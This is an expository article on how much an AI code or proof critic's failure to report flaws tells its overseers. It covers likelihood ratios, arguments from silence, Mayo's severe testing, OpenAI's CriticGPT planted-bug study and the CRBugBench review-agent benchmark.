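# What an AI critic's failure to find flaws allows its overseers to conclude

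## When a critic's silence is evidence

An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work, such as a program, a mathematical proof, a scientific paper or an answer to a question, and reports the flaws it finds. The work's author may be a person or another model. The overseer is the person or institution that decides whether to accept the work. The overseer can check any flaw the critic reports, but when the critic reports none, the overseer has to judge from the silence alone how much more to trust the work.

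Suppose a programmer proposes a forty-line change to a payment system, and an automated reviewer responds "no issues found". The maintainer wants to know how much less likely a bug is now. That depends on how often the reviewer gives this response to other changes, both those with bugs and those without, and the response doesn't include that information.

*Recall* is the share of existing flaws that the critic reports, and the *miss rate* is one minus recall. *Precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real. A *false alarm* is a reported flaw that does not exist, or the rejection of sound work. The *base rate* is the share of items that are flawed before any critic has looked. A *null critique*, or silence for short, is a critique that reports no flaw of a stated kind or above a stated severity. If a reviewer told to look only for security holes reports nothing, its critique is null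 only for security flaws.

Users notice a critic's precision because they have to deal with every false alarm. But precision is little help in judging what the critic's silence means, since a critic that reports only unclosed brackets can have perfect precision and miss nearly every flaw.

Silence about a whole work also differs from silence about one flaw in a work where the critic reported others. Suppose the reviewer of the payment system objects to a misleading variable name and a missing test, but doesn't mention a rounding error that overcharges some customers. How much the maintainer can infer from that silence depends on how often the reviewer reports a rounding error when it also has other defects to report. If it tends to stop after a few comments, that rate will be lower than its recall on changes with a single defect. The maintainer may then be too reassured by the two objections,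 taking them as a sign of close reading. The two defects may also point to hasty work, which would make a third more likely to begin with.

### How far silence moves the odds

Write F for "the item is flawed", S for "the item is sound" and N for "the critic returned a null critique". The probability that an item is flawed and gets a null critique is P(F) × P(N | F), where the second factor is the chance of silence on flawed work. For sound items it is P(S) × P(N | S). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of a flaw among the items on which the critic was silent:

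$$\frac{P(F\mid N)}{P(S\mid N)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(N\mid F)}{P(N\mid S)}$$

The odds of a flaw after the critic's silence equal the odds before it multiplied by the last fraction, which statisticians call the *negative likelihood ratio*. The further this ratio is below 1, the stronger the evidence that there is no flaw. If the ratio is 1, silence is not evidence either way.

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 items, of which 20% are flawed. It misses 30% of the flawed items and stays silent on 80% of the sound ones, so it returns null critiques on 60 flawed items and 640 sound ones. Of these 700 items, 8.6% are flawed. The formula gives the same result, since prior odds of 1 to 4 times a ratio of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 give odds of 0.094, or a probability of 8.6%. The critic's silence cuts the probability of a flaw by more than half, but about one in twelve accepted items is still flawed.

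Now take a critic with 97% recall that is silent on only 3% of sound items. It misses 6 of the 200 flawed items and passes 24 of the 800 sound ones, so 6 of its 30 null critiques, or 20%, are on flawed items. That is exactly the base rate. This critic objects to 97% of items whether or not they are flawed, so the overseer learns nothing from its silence, despite its much higher recall.

With the base rate fixed at 20%, other combinations come out as follows.

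| Flawed items missed | Sound items passed in silence | Negative likelihood ratio | Flawed share after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.13 | 3.0% |
| 30% | 80% | 0.38 | 8.6% |
| 60% | 99% | 0.61 | 13.2% |
| 3% | 3% | 1.00 | 20.0% |

The critic that passes 99% of sound work would be the most pleasant to use, but its silence is rather weak evidence that the work is sound. Null critiques from the critic that wrongly objects to 60% of sound items are among the most informative in the table, although its false objections make it a nuisance to use.

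The risk that remains after a critic finds nothing depends as much on the base rate of flaws as on the critic. If the critic misses 30% of flawed items and passes 80% of sound ones, an item it passes has a 0.8% chance of being flawed when 2% of all items were flawed at the start, and a 27% chance when half were. A maintainer who moves the same reviewer from careful engineers' work to unvetted contributions should therefore be less confident that a contribution is sound when the reviewer reports "no issues found."

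So far an item has been either flawed or sound, but a real work can have many flaws. If a critic misses each flaw 30% of the time, independently, it will miss all of three flaws only 2.7% of the time. Its silence about the whole work is therefore strong evidence that the work doesn't have many flaws, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't have just one. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because one confusing passage can make the critic miss several flaws at once.

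### Arguments from silence and from ignorance

Historians have long debated the argument from silence, which infers that an event probably did not happen because a chronicler does not mention it. The philosopher Timothy McGrew gave this inference a probabilistic form, which Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out and extends. It multiplies three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it had happened, that he would have recorded it if he had noticed it, and that the record would have survived and be known today. The product approximates the probability that we would have the mention if the event were real. If each of the three is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, silence raises it only to 0.59.

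The same questions apply to an AI critic. It has to detect the flaw and include it in the critique, and any filter for length or severity has to leave it in when the critique goes to the overseer. The product of these probabilities can be low even when each is fairly high. The problem is worse in Milstead's own example, because the silence is second-hand. The Victorian writer Walter Cassels argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius does not mention Papias referring to them. That argument depends on six probabilities instead of three. Starting from 0.5, the probability that Papias did not know these Gospels rises to 0.79 if each of the six is 0.95, but only to about 0.51 if each is 0.6. An overseer who reads one model's summary of another model's critique is in roughly the same position as Eusebius's readers.

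The historical model overstates how much evidence a critic's silence provides. Milstead takes the probability of silence, if the event did not occur, to be close to 1. That is reasonable for chroniclers, who seldom report the specific event in question if it didn't happen, but critics do invent flaws. The critic with 97% recall in the table would look excellent by the three questions alone, but its silence is worthless because it is about as likely to report a flaw when there is none.

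Logic textbooks discuss a related worry, the argument from ignorance, which infers that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir note that textbooks have treated this as a fallacy since John Locke, while scientists draw conclusions from negative evidence all the time. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) explains the discrepancy as a matter of degree. The textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, but nothing is wrong with their structure. "Nobody has disproved ghosts" and "fifty well-run trials found no toxic effect" have the same form, but only the second comes from a procedure that would probably have turned something up. *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) concludes more generally that the content of such arguments makes them good or bad. So neither "silence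 is evidence" nor "silence is never evidence" can be right as a blanket rule for critics, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the critic was to report a flaw if there was one.

The critic's rates of objecting to flawed and sound work also determine whether an objection is stronger evidence than silence. In the worked example, an objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.70/0.20 = 3.5, while silence divides them by about 2.7. The objection is stronger evidence only because this critic is more predictable on sound work than on flawed work. If it were more predictable on flawed work, silence would be stronger evidence.

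The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined an everyday version of these arguments in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Someone who has heard nothing of an earthquake in the capital concludes that there wasn't one, and is usually justified. The inference depends on what Goldberg calls coverage reliability, which means that the people and outlets one relies on would have found out about such an event and reported it. For a critic, coverage depends on practical details that are easy to forget. If the reviewer never received the file with the rounding error, or the maintainer checks for comments before the review has finished, the silence has nothing to do with the quality of the code.

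How much a critic's silence means also depends on its incentives. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, which models the problem as a Bayesian network, attributes the force of a person's silence to a conflict between what the person would like the audience to believe and constraints such as the need to be accurate. If a rival would love to deny an unflattering story but doesn't, that is some evidence the story is true. By analogy, silence should be stronger evidence from a critic whose training rewarded it for finding bugs and penalised it for inventing them than from one whose training favoured agreeable replies. This is only a guess about the two rates in the formula, and it would be better to measure them.

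### Severe tests and the dispute over base rates

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, assesses evidence by the quality of the test rather than by degrees of belief. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she sets two conditions for data to warrant a hypothesis. The hypothesis has to agree with the data, and with high probability it would not have passed so well if it were false. She calls this probability *severity*, which is a property of the test and not a measure of how serious a flaw is. Mayo (2024) gives the minimal version, that we have no evidence for a claim if little or nothing has been done that would have found it flawed.

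Mayo's requirement is almost a rule for reading null critiques if the hypothesis is "this work is sound." Under her stronger principle, there is evidence for a claim when a test "highly capable of finding flaws" finds few or none. She adds that a sincere attempt to find flaws is not enough, so ten pages of visible reasoning before "no issues found" can't replace knowing the critic's recall.

Her treatment of non-significant results shows how much we can conclude when a test finds nothing. One of her examples tests whether the mean temperature of a body of water exceeds 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The standard error is one degree, and a sample mean of 152 or more counts as significant. Suppose the sample mean is 151, which is not significant. If the true mean were 153, a sample mean above 151 would occur about 98% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the true mean is lower than 153.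 If the true mean were 151.5, a sample mean above 151 would occur only 69% of the time, so the result is poor evidence that the true mean is lower than 151.5. Similarly, a critic's failure to find flaws can rule out the kinds and sizes of flaw that it nearly always reports, but does little to change how likely subtler ones are.

On Mayo's account, silence from the critic with 97% recall that passes only 3% of sound items easily meets the second condition, since a flawed item would almost surely have drawn an objection, but it fails the first. In a footnote, Mayo cites a requirement from her work with the statistician Aris Spanos that data agree with a hypothesis only if they are more probable when it is true than when it is false. This critic's silence is equally probable either way. Mayo and the Bayesian therefore reach the same verdict here, but a small change in the critic would end their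 agreement. If it passed 6% of sound items instead of 3%, the two conditions, taken literally, would count the work as having passed a test of severity 0.97. The odds formula, starting from a 20% chance of a flaw, would still leave an 11% chance. An overseer who works with severity should also ask for the rate of silence on sound work.

The deeper disagreement is about the base rate. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025) reviews an argument that the philosopher Colin Howson brought against Mayo in 1997. In his example, one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test gives the wrong result for 5% of people with it and 5% of people without it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the hypothesis that they have the disease has passed a severe test, yet the chance that they have it is only about 2%. Howson concluded that passing a severe test is by itself no indication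 of truth. The same argument applies to critics. If only one submission in a thousand is sound, and a critic misses 5% of the flawed ones and passes 95% of the sound ones, then a submission in which the critic finds no flaws has passed a severe test but is still about 98% likely to be flawed.

Mayo answers that her methods were never meant for such a case. Dethier reports that she allows the error statistician, like anyone else, to use a population's known frequency when the item really is a random draw from that population. She resists applying the frequency to a particular member. *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), a post on her blog Error Statistics, gives the example of a student called Isaac. He has scored very high on tests that an unready student would do so well on only 5% of the time, but he comes from Fewready Town, where one student in a thousand is ready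 for college. If we take 0.001 as Isaac's own probability of being ready before the tests, it rises to only about 2% after them. Mayo calls this use of the town's frequency a fallacy. She objects that with such a starting point, the tests could hardly ever have produced evidence that Isaac was ready, even if he was, and that a student from a town where more students are ready would need lower scores to earn the same verdict.

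Spanos (2010) answers the same charge on behalf of frequentist testing, Mayo's school, which does not assign probabilities to hypotheses. Peter Achinstein, another critic of Mayo, asks why passing a test should be a reason to believe anything if it does not yield a probability. Mayo replies that scientists want to know how well a claim has been probed, which is different from how probable it is. For a Bayesian, then, a null critique changes how strongly the overseer should believe that the work is sound, while for Mayo it shows that the work has survived a test of a certain quality. Mayo would require a separate argument for any further conclusion.

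Dethier finds some support for Mayo in the theory of knowledge. Someone who throws away a lottery ticket because it will almost certainly lose is almost certainly right, but would have thrown away the winner too. Many philosophers deny that such a person *knows* the ticket is a loser. Similarly, if 1% of code changes have bugs, a critic that never reports anything is right 99% of the time, but it would be just as silent about a buggy change. A Bayesian would also give its silence no weight, since the likelihood ratio is 1. Overall, Dethier concludes that Howson misread classical statistics and that Achinstein's version rests on a largely undefended assumption about what we care about, but that Isaac's case is unlikely to persuade anyone who did not already lean Mayo's way.

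The dispute matters less when an overseer has an observed frequency to use as the base rate. A company that merges thousands of changes a month, and later learns which of them broke something, has such a frequency, and both sides would let the company use it. A single unusual proof is closer to Isaac's case. Its base rate might be that of all proofs, of proofs by this author, or of proofs this long, and these rates can differ tenfold. In that case, the defensible course is to report the critic's two rates and let each reader supply the starting odds. When a critic finds no flaws, some readers will leave out the starting odds altogether. This amounts to treating the critic's recall as the probability that the work is sound, which nobody in this debate defends.

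Mayo also objects to selection. Her examples include a trialist who searches subgroups until one shows a benefit, and a researcher who keeps sampling until the result is significant. The equivalent here is to rerun a critic until it returns nothing and then forward only the last output. If the critic from the worked example misses a flawed item 30% of the time on each independent run, five tries will produce at least one null critique on 83% of flawed items and on practically all sound ones. An overseer who sees only the null critique would think the risk of a flaw had fallen from 20% to 8.6%, when it had fallen only to about 17%. A Bayesian who sees every run avoids this mistake too, because the discarded objections are also evidence. Four objections followed by one null critique put the chance of a flaw at about 93%. The mistake comes from the missing record, so overseers have good reason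 to insist on seeing all the runs.

### Why researchers plant errors

All of this presupposes that somebody knows the critic's miss rate. John Lange, writing about historians in 1966, doubted that anyone could establish the corresponding rate for a chronicler, since the event in question may be the only one of its type. A critic is easier to study because an experimenter can run it on a thousand works. But the experimenter can count a miss only if someone else knows about the flaw, and nobody has a complete list of the flaws in ordinary work. Statistical methods can estimate the number of undiscovered flaws, under assumptions of their own. Researchers therefore insert errors on purpose. They take a work they believe to be sound, change a sign in a proof or a comparison in a program, and count how often the critic reports the change. They also run the critic on the unaltered copy, as a control,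 to estimate how often it stays silent on sound work. That copy may contain natural errors, however, so an objection the experimenter scores as a false alarm may be correct.

The main worry is that planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A planted error can clash with the surrounding text, which its author wrote with the correct version in mind. A natural error has often shaped everything after it, so the work stays consistent, and the author and perhaps some reviewers have already missed it. On the other hand, someone trying to fool a critic can plant errors that are subtler than most accidental ones. Recall also depends on the mix of defects. A recall of 70% could be an average of 95% on wrong variable names and 20% on errors of timing between processes, so the same critic would have a different recall on a different mix. If the critic in the worked example misses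 30% of planted errors but 60% of natural ones, 15.8% of the items it doesn't flag are flawed, instead of 8.6%. If the planted errors were harder to find and it misses only 10% of natural ones, the figure is 3%.

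## CriticGPT and the bugs inserted by contractors

In June 2024 OpenAI published the first large planted-error test of a critic trained to find errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then comments on what is wrong with the answer. OpenAI wanted the critic to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. The company trains its models on those ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a contractor overlooks a bug and rates the answer highly, the training rewards the bug.

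In an earlier study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw, along with a critique that would expose it. Other people found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with model-written critiques. The 2024 study replaced summaries with code that users had actually requested, and its critic was trained mostly on planted errors.

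CriticGPT's models are long superseded. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, who built a later code reviewer at OpenAI, wrote that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". It saw single snippets, and the answers in its altered training data averaged about 400 tokens. Current review agents work on whole repositories, where the best agent in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) catches about 72% of bugs. CriticGPT's catch rates are out of date, but anyone measuring what a critic misses faces the same choices that produced them.

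### How a contractor planted a bug

Each item began as a ChatGPT answer that was at least half Python. The researchers kept the largest block of code, and a contractor edited it to introduce a subtle bug. In the paper's example, a function returns *n* separate empty lists, and the contractor rewrites one line so that the function returns the same list *n* times. The program still runs and looks tidier, but changing any one of the lists now changes all of them.

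The contractor then wrote an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it in someone else's code. Next they ran an AI critic on the altered program and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three sampled critiques. If the critic kept finding the bug, the contractor was supposed to think of a trickier one, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.

Finally, the same contractor compared several critiques of the altered program, including one made from their own explanation. They rated each on a seven-point scale for whether it pointed out the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem. They also gave an overall rating. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

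The last step works because the rater knows where the bug is. Someone comparing two critiques of unaltered code may miss a serious problem that both leave out and so rate both too highly. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other much more about whether a critique contained a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in the team's automated evaluations.

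### What the people and the models caught

The researchers held back some of the altered programs for the test and collected critiques of them from contractors, ChatGPT and CriticGPT. Raters did not know who had written which critique, and nobody rated their own. The contractors caught about a quarter of the inserted bugs, ChatGPT about three quarters, and CriticGPT about 85%. These figures are approximate because the paper shows the catch rates only in a bar chart.

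The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per item. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors caught fewer bugs than the models, in order of importance: they made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance), and some of the bugs were hard. They add that some people could surely outperform the models, and that these contractors are representative of those OpenAI employs.

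When a reviewer who misses three quarters of such bugs finds nothing, that provides little reassurance. Even if the reviewer never objected to sound code, finding nothing would lower a 20% chance of a bug only to about 16%. The same calculation for CriticGPT requires knowing how often it finds nothing in sound code, which this study can't show because every program in both test sets had a known bug. The 85% figure is the share of those bugs that CriticGPT caught.

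Contractors also worked in teams with CriticGPT, editing its comments. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms and did little to catch bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

### Selecting bugs because a critic missed them

Without the three-sample check, contractors paid to plant bugs might have planted easy ones. McAleese and colleagues report that the check made the bugs noticeably harder to find, for the research team as well as for the critics. But it also makes the measured recall depend on which critic did the checking.

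Suppose half of the bugs that contractors draft are wrong loop limits and half are misused libraries. On any one run, critic A catches 95% of the wrong loop limits and 40% of the misused libraries, so its recall on the drafts is 67.5%. The contractors keep only bugs that A misses at least once in three independent runs. That leaves about 14% of the loop limits and 94% of the misused libraries, and A's recall on the remaining bugs is 47%. Critic B catches 40% of the loop limits and 95% of the misused libraries. Its recall on the drafts is also 67.5%, but its recall on the bugs the contractors kept is 88%. Anyone who saw only the results on those bugs would think that B's failure to find a flaw was much stronger evidence of correct code than A's.

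OpenAI's case is messier than this, since the team twice updated the critic that contractors tried to fool. Many of the bugs were selected to fool ChatGPT, and many to fool an early CriticGPT. Some of CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT may therefore come from this selection, but how much is unknown. CriticGPT also had the advantage of having trained on bugs planted by the same pool of people. Neither problem explains why the contractors did so much worse than ChatGPT, which had no special training on planted bugs and was one of the models the bugs were selected to fool.

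Another result in the paper shows how much the choice of cases can change recall, even when a different model selects them. The team trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, partly to check that the inserted bugs weren't obviously recognizable. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug only about 54% of the time.

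The same thing happens outside code. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took standard language tests, removed the questions that were easy for one model, and ran 18 models on the rest. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. Scores fell for every model but fell furthest for those built on the same base as the filter, and the models' ranking became unstable.

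The filtered tests also contained more questions on which human annotators disagreed. The equivalent for planted bugs would be an edit that the critic does not flag because it is barely a bug. That does not seem to have been a large problem for OpenAI, whose raters judged the inserted bugs more severe on average than bugs found in ordinary answers.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tests 12 models as reviewers of hardware designs, handles the issue by putting the 22 designs that at least half of the models got wrong into a separate "Hard" set. Mahmud describes this set as a target for future models, not an unbiased estimate of how the tested models perform. This separation seems right to methodologically minded readers and has no drawback, provided the unselected cases can still be reported.

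### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

OpenAI had a second test set of programming answers that a contractor had already rated poorly and in which they had pointed out a clear problem. These "human detected" bugs are natural errors, since ChatGPT made them itself. They are also easier for people to find and less severe on average.

CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on detected bugs. On inserted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, but on detected bugs they preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time. A bigger concern for anyone interpreting a critic's failure to find flaws is that the version of CriticGPT without an added search step beat ChatGPT on inserted bugs but could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on detected ones. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to a more conservative critic and partly to less training compute. They also observe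 that the critic "learns to omit" many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs it was trained on.

An overseer who reads a critique that reports no flaws wants to know about bugs that nobody has found yet, and neither test set is a sample of those. Inserted bugs are deliberate edits, usually in one place, made by a person who can already explain them. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer and that the work did not deal with these. Detected bugs occur naturally, but they are in the test set because a person noticed them. If the bugs that people overlook also tend to be hard for models, recall on detected bugs will overstate how well the critic finds overlooked ones. CriticGPT can still catch some of what people miss, since it found serious problems in answers that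 a first rater had called "flawless".

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to testing critics on hard, naturally occurring bugs. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming-contest problems and paired solutions that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help them, because the critic could not spot the bugs. The researchers suspect a mismatch in effort, since finding each pair took many samples and writing each critique took only one. Whatever the cause, an 85% catch rate on inserted bugs would have been a poor guide to what overseers could conclude when the critic found no bug in these programs.

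Engineers who test software by injecting faults met a similar problem much earlier. Natella and Cotroneo (2013), in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems and found that up to 72% of injected faults did not represent the faults left in finished software, because ordinary regression tests consistently caught them. They addressed this by discarding those easy faults. OpenAI's check was similar, but it filtered with critics closely related to the ones it was evaluating, while Natella and Cotroneo's filter imitates the testing that real faults have already escaped.

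Planted errors can be easier or harder to find than natural ones, depending on how they are made. Mahmud compared two kinds of bug on the same 42 hardware designs. Real bugs came from models' failed attempts to write the design, and synthetic ones came from a program that changed a single operator in correct code. Across the 12 reviewers, 28 of 504 real bugs went unreported, compared with 9 of 504 synthetic ones. The reviewers rejected correct designs about equally often in both cases, so someone who relied on the synthetic bugs would have thought silence was about three times as strong as it really was as evidence that a design was correct. OpenAI's contractors put more thought into their bugs, which also had to get past a critic, so the bias could easily run the other way for many natural errors.

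### Finding more and inventing more

McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that a critique with more claims was more likely to mention the bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or a problem that did not exist. They built a search procedure to control this trade-off when the critic runs, without retraining it.

Each comment in a CriticGPT critique is attached to a highlighted passage of the code. The procedure forces the critic to begin a highlight, samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores best. It then forces another highlight and repeats, for four rounds in all, which yields 28 candidate critiques. The winner is the candidate *c* with the highest value of

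$$r(c)+\lambda\,h(c)$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of highlighted passages, and λ is a bonus per highlight that the operator sets. The four values of λ in the study produced critiques with two, three, four and five highlights on average. The headline results use four.

Suppose one candidate critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, and a longer one has four highlights and a score of 0.7. With λ at 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1. With λ at 0.2, the longer one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. If only the longer critique mentions the rounding error in a payment system, the maintainer hears about it only when λ is 0.2, even though the model, the code and the candidate critiques haven't changed.

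The forced highlight also means that this version of CriticGPT comments on something in every program, including a perfect one. Overseers can therefore observe only that it did not report a particular flaw, or any flaw above some severity.

When a critic can return an empty critique, the operator's setting affects how strongly that result suggests a program has no serious bug. Suppose an operator runs one model at two settings on 1,000 programs, 200 of which have a serious bug.

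| Setting | Buggy programs passed in silence | Sound programs passed in silence | Buggy share after silence | Buggy share after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 30 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 7.0% | 30% |
| Cautious | 100 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 12.2% | 56% |

At the cautious setting, more than half of the critic's objections are to programs that have a bug. But a program it doesn't object to still has a 12.2% chance of having one, compared with 7.0% at the talkative setting.

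Instructions in plain language can have a similar effect. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) studied an AI auditor on programs that had already passed their visible tests. When he added one sentence telling it to look for what those tests did not cover, recall rose by 30.9 percentage points and objections to correct code rose by 20.7. He concludes that "a recall number is an operating point" and should not be quoted without the matching false-alarm rate.

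An overseer also cannot guess the setting from a model's size or price. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared two Claude models on 150 code changes. The larger, more expensive model was more cautious. Its precision was 56%, compared with 49% for the smaller model, but it missed 17 more bugs.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say that they accepted somewhat lower recall in CriticGPT's successor because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Their measure of recall has the same weakness as the detected bugs of 2024, since it covers only problems that people had already confirmed. They want the reviewer to comment when the expected saving from a correct comment exceeds the time needed to check it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. Suppose catching a bug saves 10 hours, checking a comment takes 2, and a false alarm does another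 5 hours' worth of damage. A comment is then worth making only if it is at least 47% likely to be correct. A reviewer following this rule would leave out a serious bug that it rated 40% likely, and the developer would see the same empty review as if it had found nothing suspicious.

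## Review agents tested on bugs from real repositories

Researchers can use a project's history to test how well a critic finds bugs that nobody planted. Developers have found and fixed many bugs in any large repository, and its version-control system keeps the code as it was before each fix. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a study by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, used such records to build a benchmark, CRBugBench. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two proprietary repositories at one large company. Each task is a *pull request*, a set of code changes that a developer proposes to merge into a project, and contains a bug that people later confirmed.

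### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

Half of the open-source tasks use bugs that a human reviewer caught before the change was merged. The researchers collected 1.4 million review threads from merged pull requests and filtered out comments that were written by bots or the change's own author, or that developers had rejected. They sampled 8,639 of the remaining threads and had a language model discard those about style, naming and other matters that aren't bugs, which left 865 bugs. The agent reviews the code as it stood when the human reviewer commented.

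The other half are bugs that got through review and were reported later. For these, the repository's history contains the fix but doesn't record which earlier change introduced the bug. The researchers traced that change with SZZ, a method Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. Suppose a developer corrects a rounding error in a payment system by rewriting two lines. The version-control system records which earlier change last touched each line, and SZZ treats that change as the source of the error. If the lines lead back to several changes, CRBugBench uses the one that last touched the most lines.

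SZZ often blames the wrong change. If the two lines already contained the rounding error when someone reformatted them, SZZ will blame the reformatting. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) tested six versions of the method on 76,000 bug fixes in the Linux kernel, and one of them, R-SZZ, reached a precision of 59%. The CRBugBench team therefore had a model check whether the blamed lines introduced the bug, which cut 1,168 candidates to 736. Removing vague bug reports left 689. The researchers then checked 40 bugs from the finished pipeline by hand and judged 37 to be real bugs that a reviewer could have detected.

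This procedure favours bugs that can be traced to a single earlier change. SZZ cannot trace a fix that only adds lines, such as one that adds a forgotten check for an empty list, because there is no old line to start from. The researchers also kept the 12 fixes per repository whose lines led back most clearly to one change, so bugs caused by several changes together are probably rare in the benchmark.

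The agent gets the repository, the proposed change, and the change's title and description. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of estimated severity. A panel of three models from different companies compares each finding with the original reviewer's comment or bug report, and the majority decides whether the finding identifies the same bug. The researchers also judged 40 reviews themselves and agreed almost perfectly with the panel. The main score is the share of bugs that an agent identifies in its top five findings.

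### What the agents found and missed

Claude Opus 5, the best of the ten models, named 71.9% of the open-source bugs in its top five findings. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, named 47.7%. The newest models in the study date from July 2026, so current agents probably do better.

The researchers ran four of the models on the proprietary repositories, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks, and this difference explains about a fifth of the gap. The researchers suspect that missing domain knowledge also contributes. The models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes in training, which can't have happened with the private code. Whatever the cause, a company that assumes its own agent's recall matches the public figure will be too reassured when the agent finds nothing.

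In a regression that held other factors constant, agents were more likely to miss bugs that require knowledge from outside the changed lines. If an agent has an even chance of naming such a bug, it has about a 72% chance of naming an otherwise similar one that is visible in the changed lines. Agents also missed more bugs in pull requests that fix another bug than in those that add a feature. If an agent has an even chance of naming a bug in a new feature, it has a 34% chance of naming a similar one in a fix. The researchers think that agents reviewing a fix concentrate on whether it works and overlook what else it breaks. Agents also missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed source code with tests or configuration. They missed more usability bugs and more minor ones. The size of the repository and the programming language made no clear difference. An agent's failure to find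 bugs is therefore less reassuring in a sprawling bug fix than in a short, self-contained feature.

According to their logs, the agents spent 75% of their steps opening files and searching, and 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps, and this helped it find a few bugs that the other models missed. On one task, it installed a development kit and built a small program to prove that a file was missing from the finished software.

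An agent that is allowed to run code may not test the code under review. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had OpenAI's Codex agent review 300 short programs and allowed it to run them. Codex used commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. Such a run can show that the correction works, but not that the original was wrong.

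When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. In CRBugBench, the six frontier models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported a problem in that file in 80.2%, and named the actual bug in 56.2%. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with security flaws. In 68% of misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but described a different mechanism. An overseer who sees in the log that the agent read the relevant file therefore learns little about whether the file is sound.

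The models missed some bugs because they accepted the author's descriptions or code as correct. In a task from the Selenium project, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. In a task from Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the defective line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

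### Bugs that got past human reviewers

All ten models found fewer of the bugs that people discovered only after merging. The table shows the share of bugs that seven of the models named in their top five findings.

| Model | Bugs that reviewers caught before merging | Bugs that people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
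| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

Faulty tasks could explain some of the gap, since only the bugs found after merging depend on SZZ. But even if all three faulty bugs in the hand-checked sample came from that half of the benchmark, about 15% of the half would be faulty, and Opus 5's recall on its valid tasks would be about 76%, still below 79.6%. A more likely explanation is that human reviewers and agents have trouble with many of the same bugs. Earlier studies found that human reviewers also struggle with defects that depend on code elsewhere.

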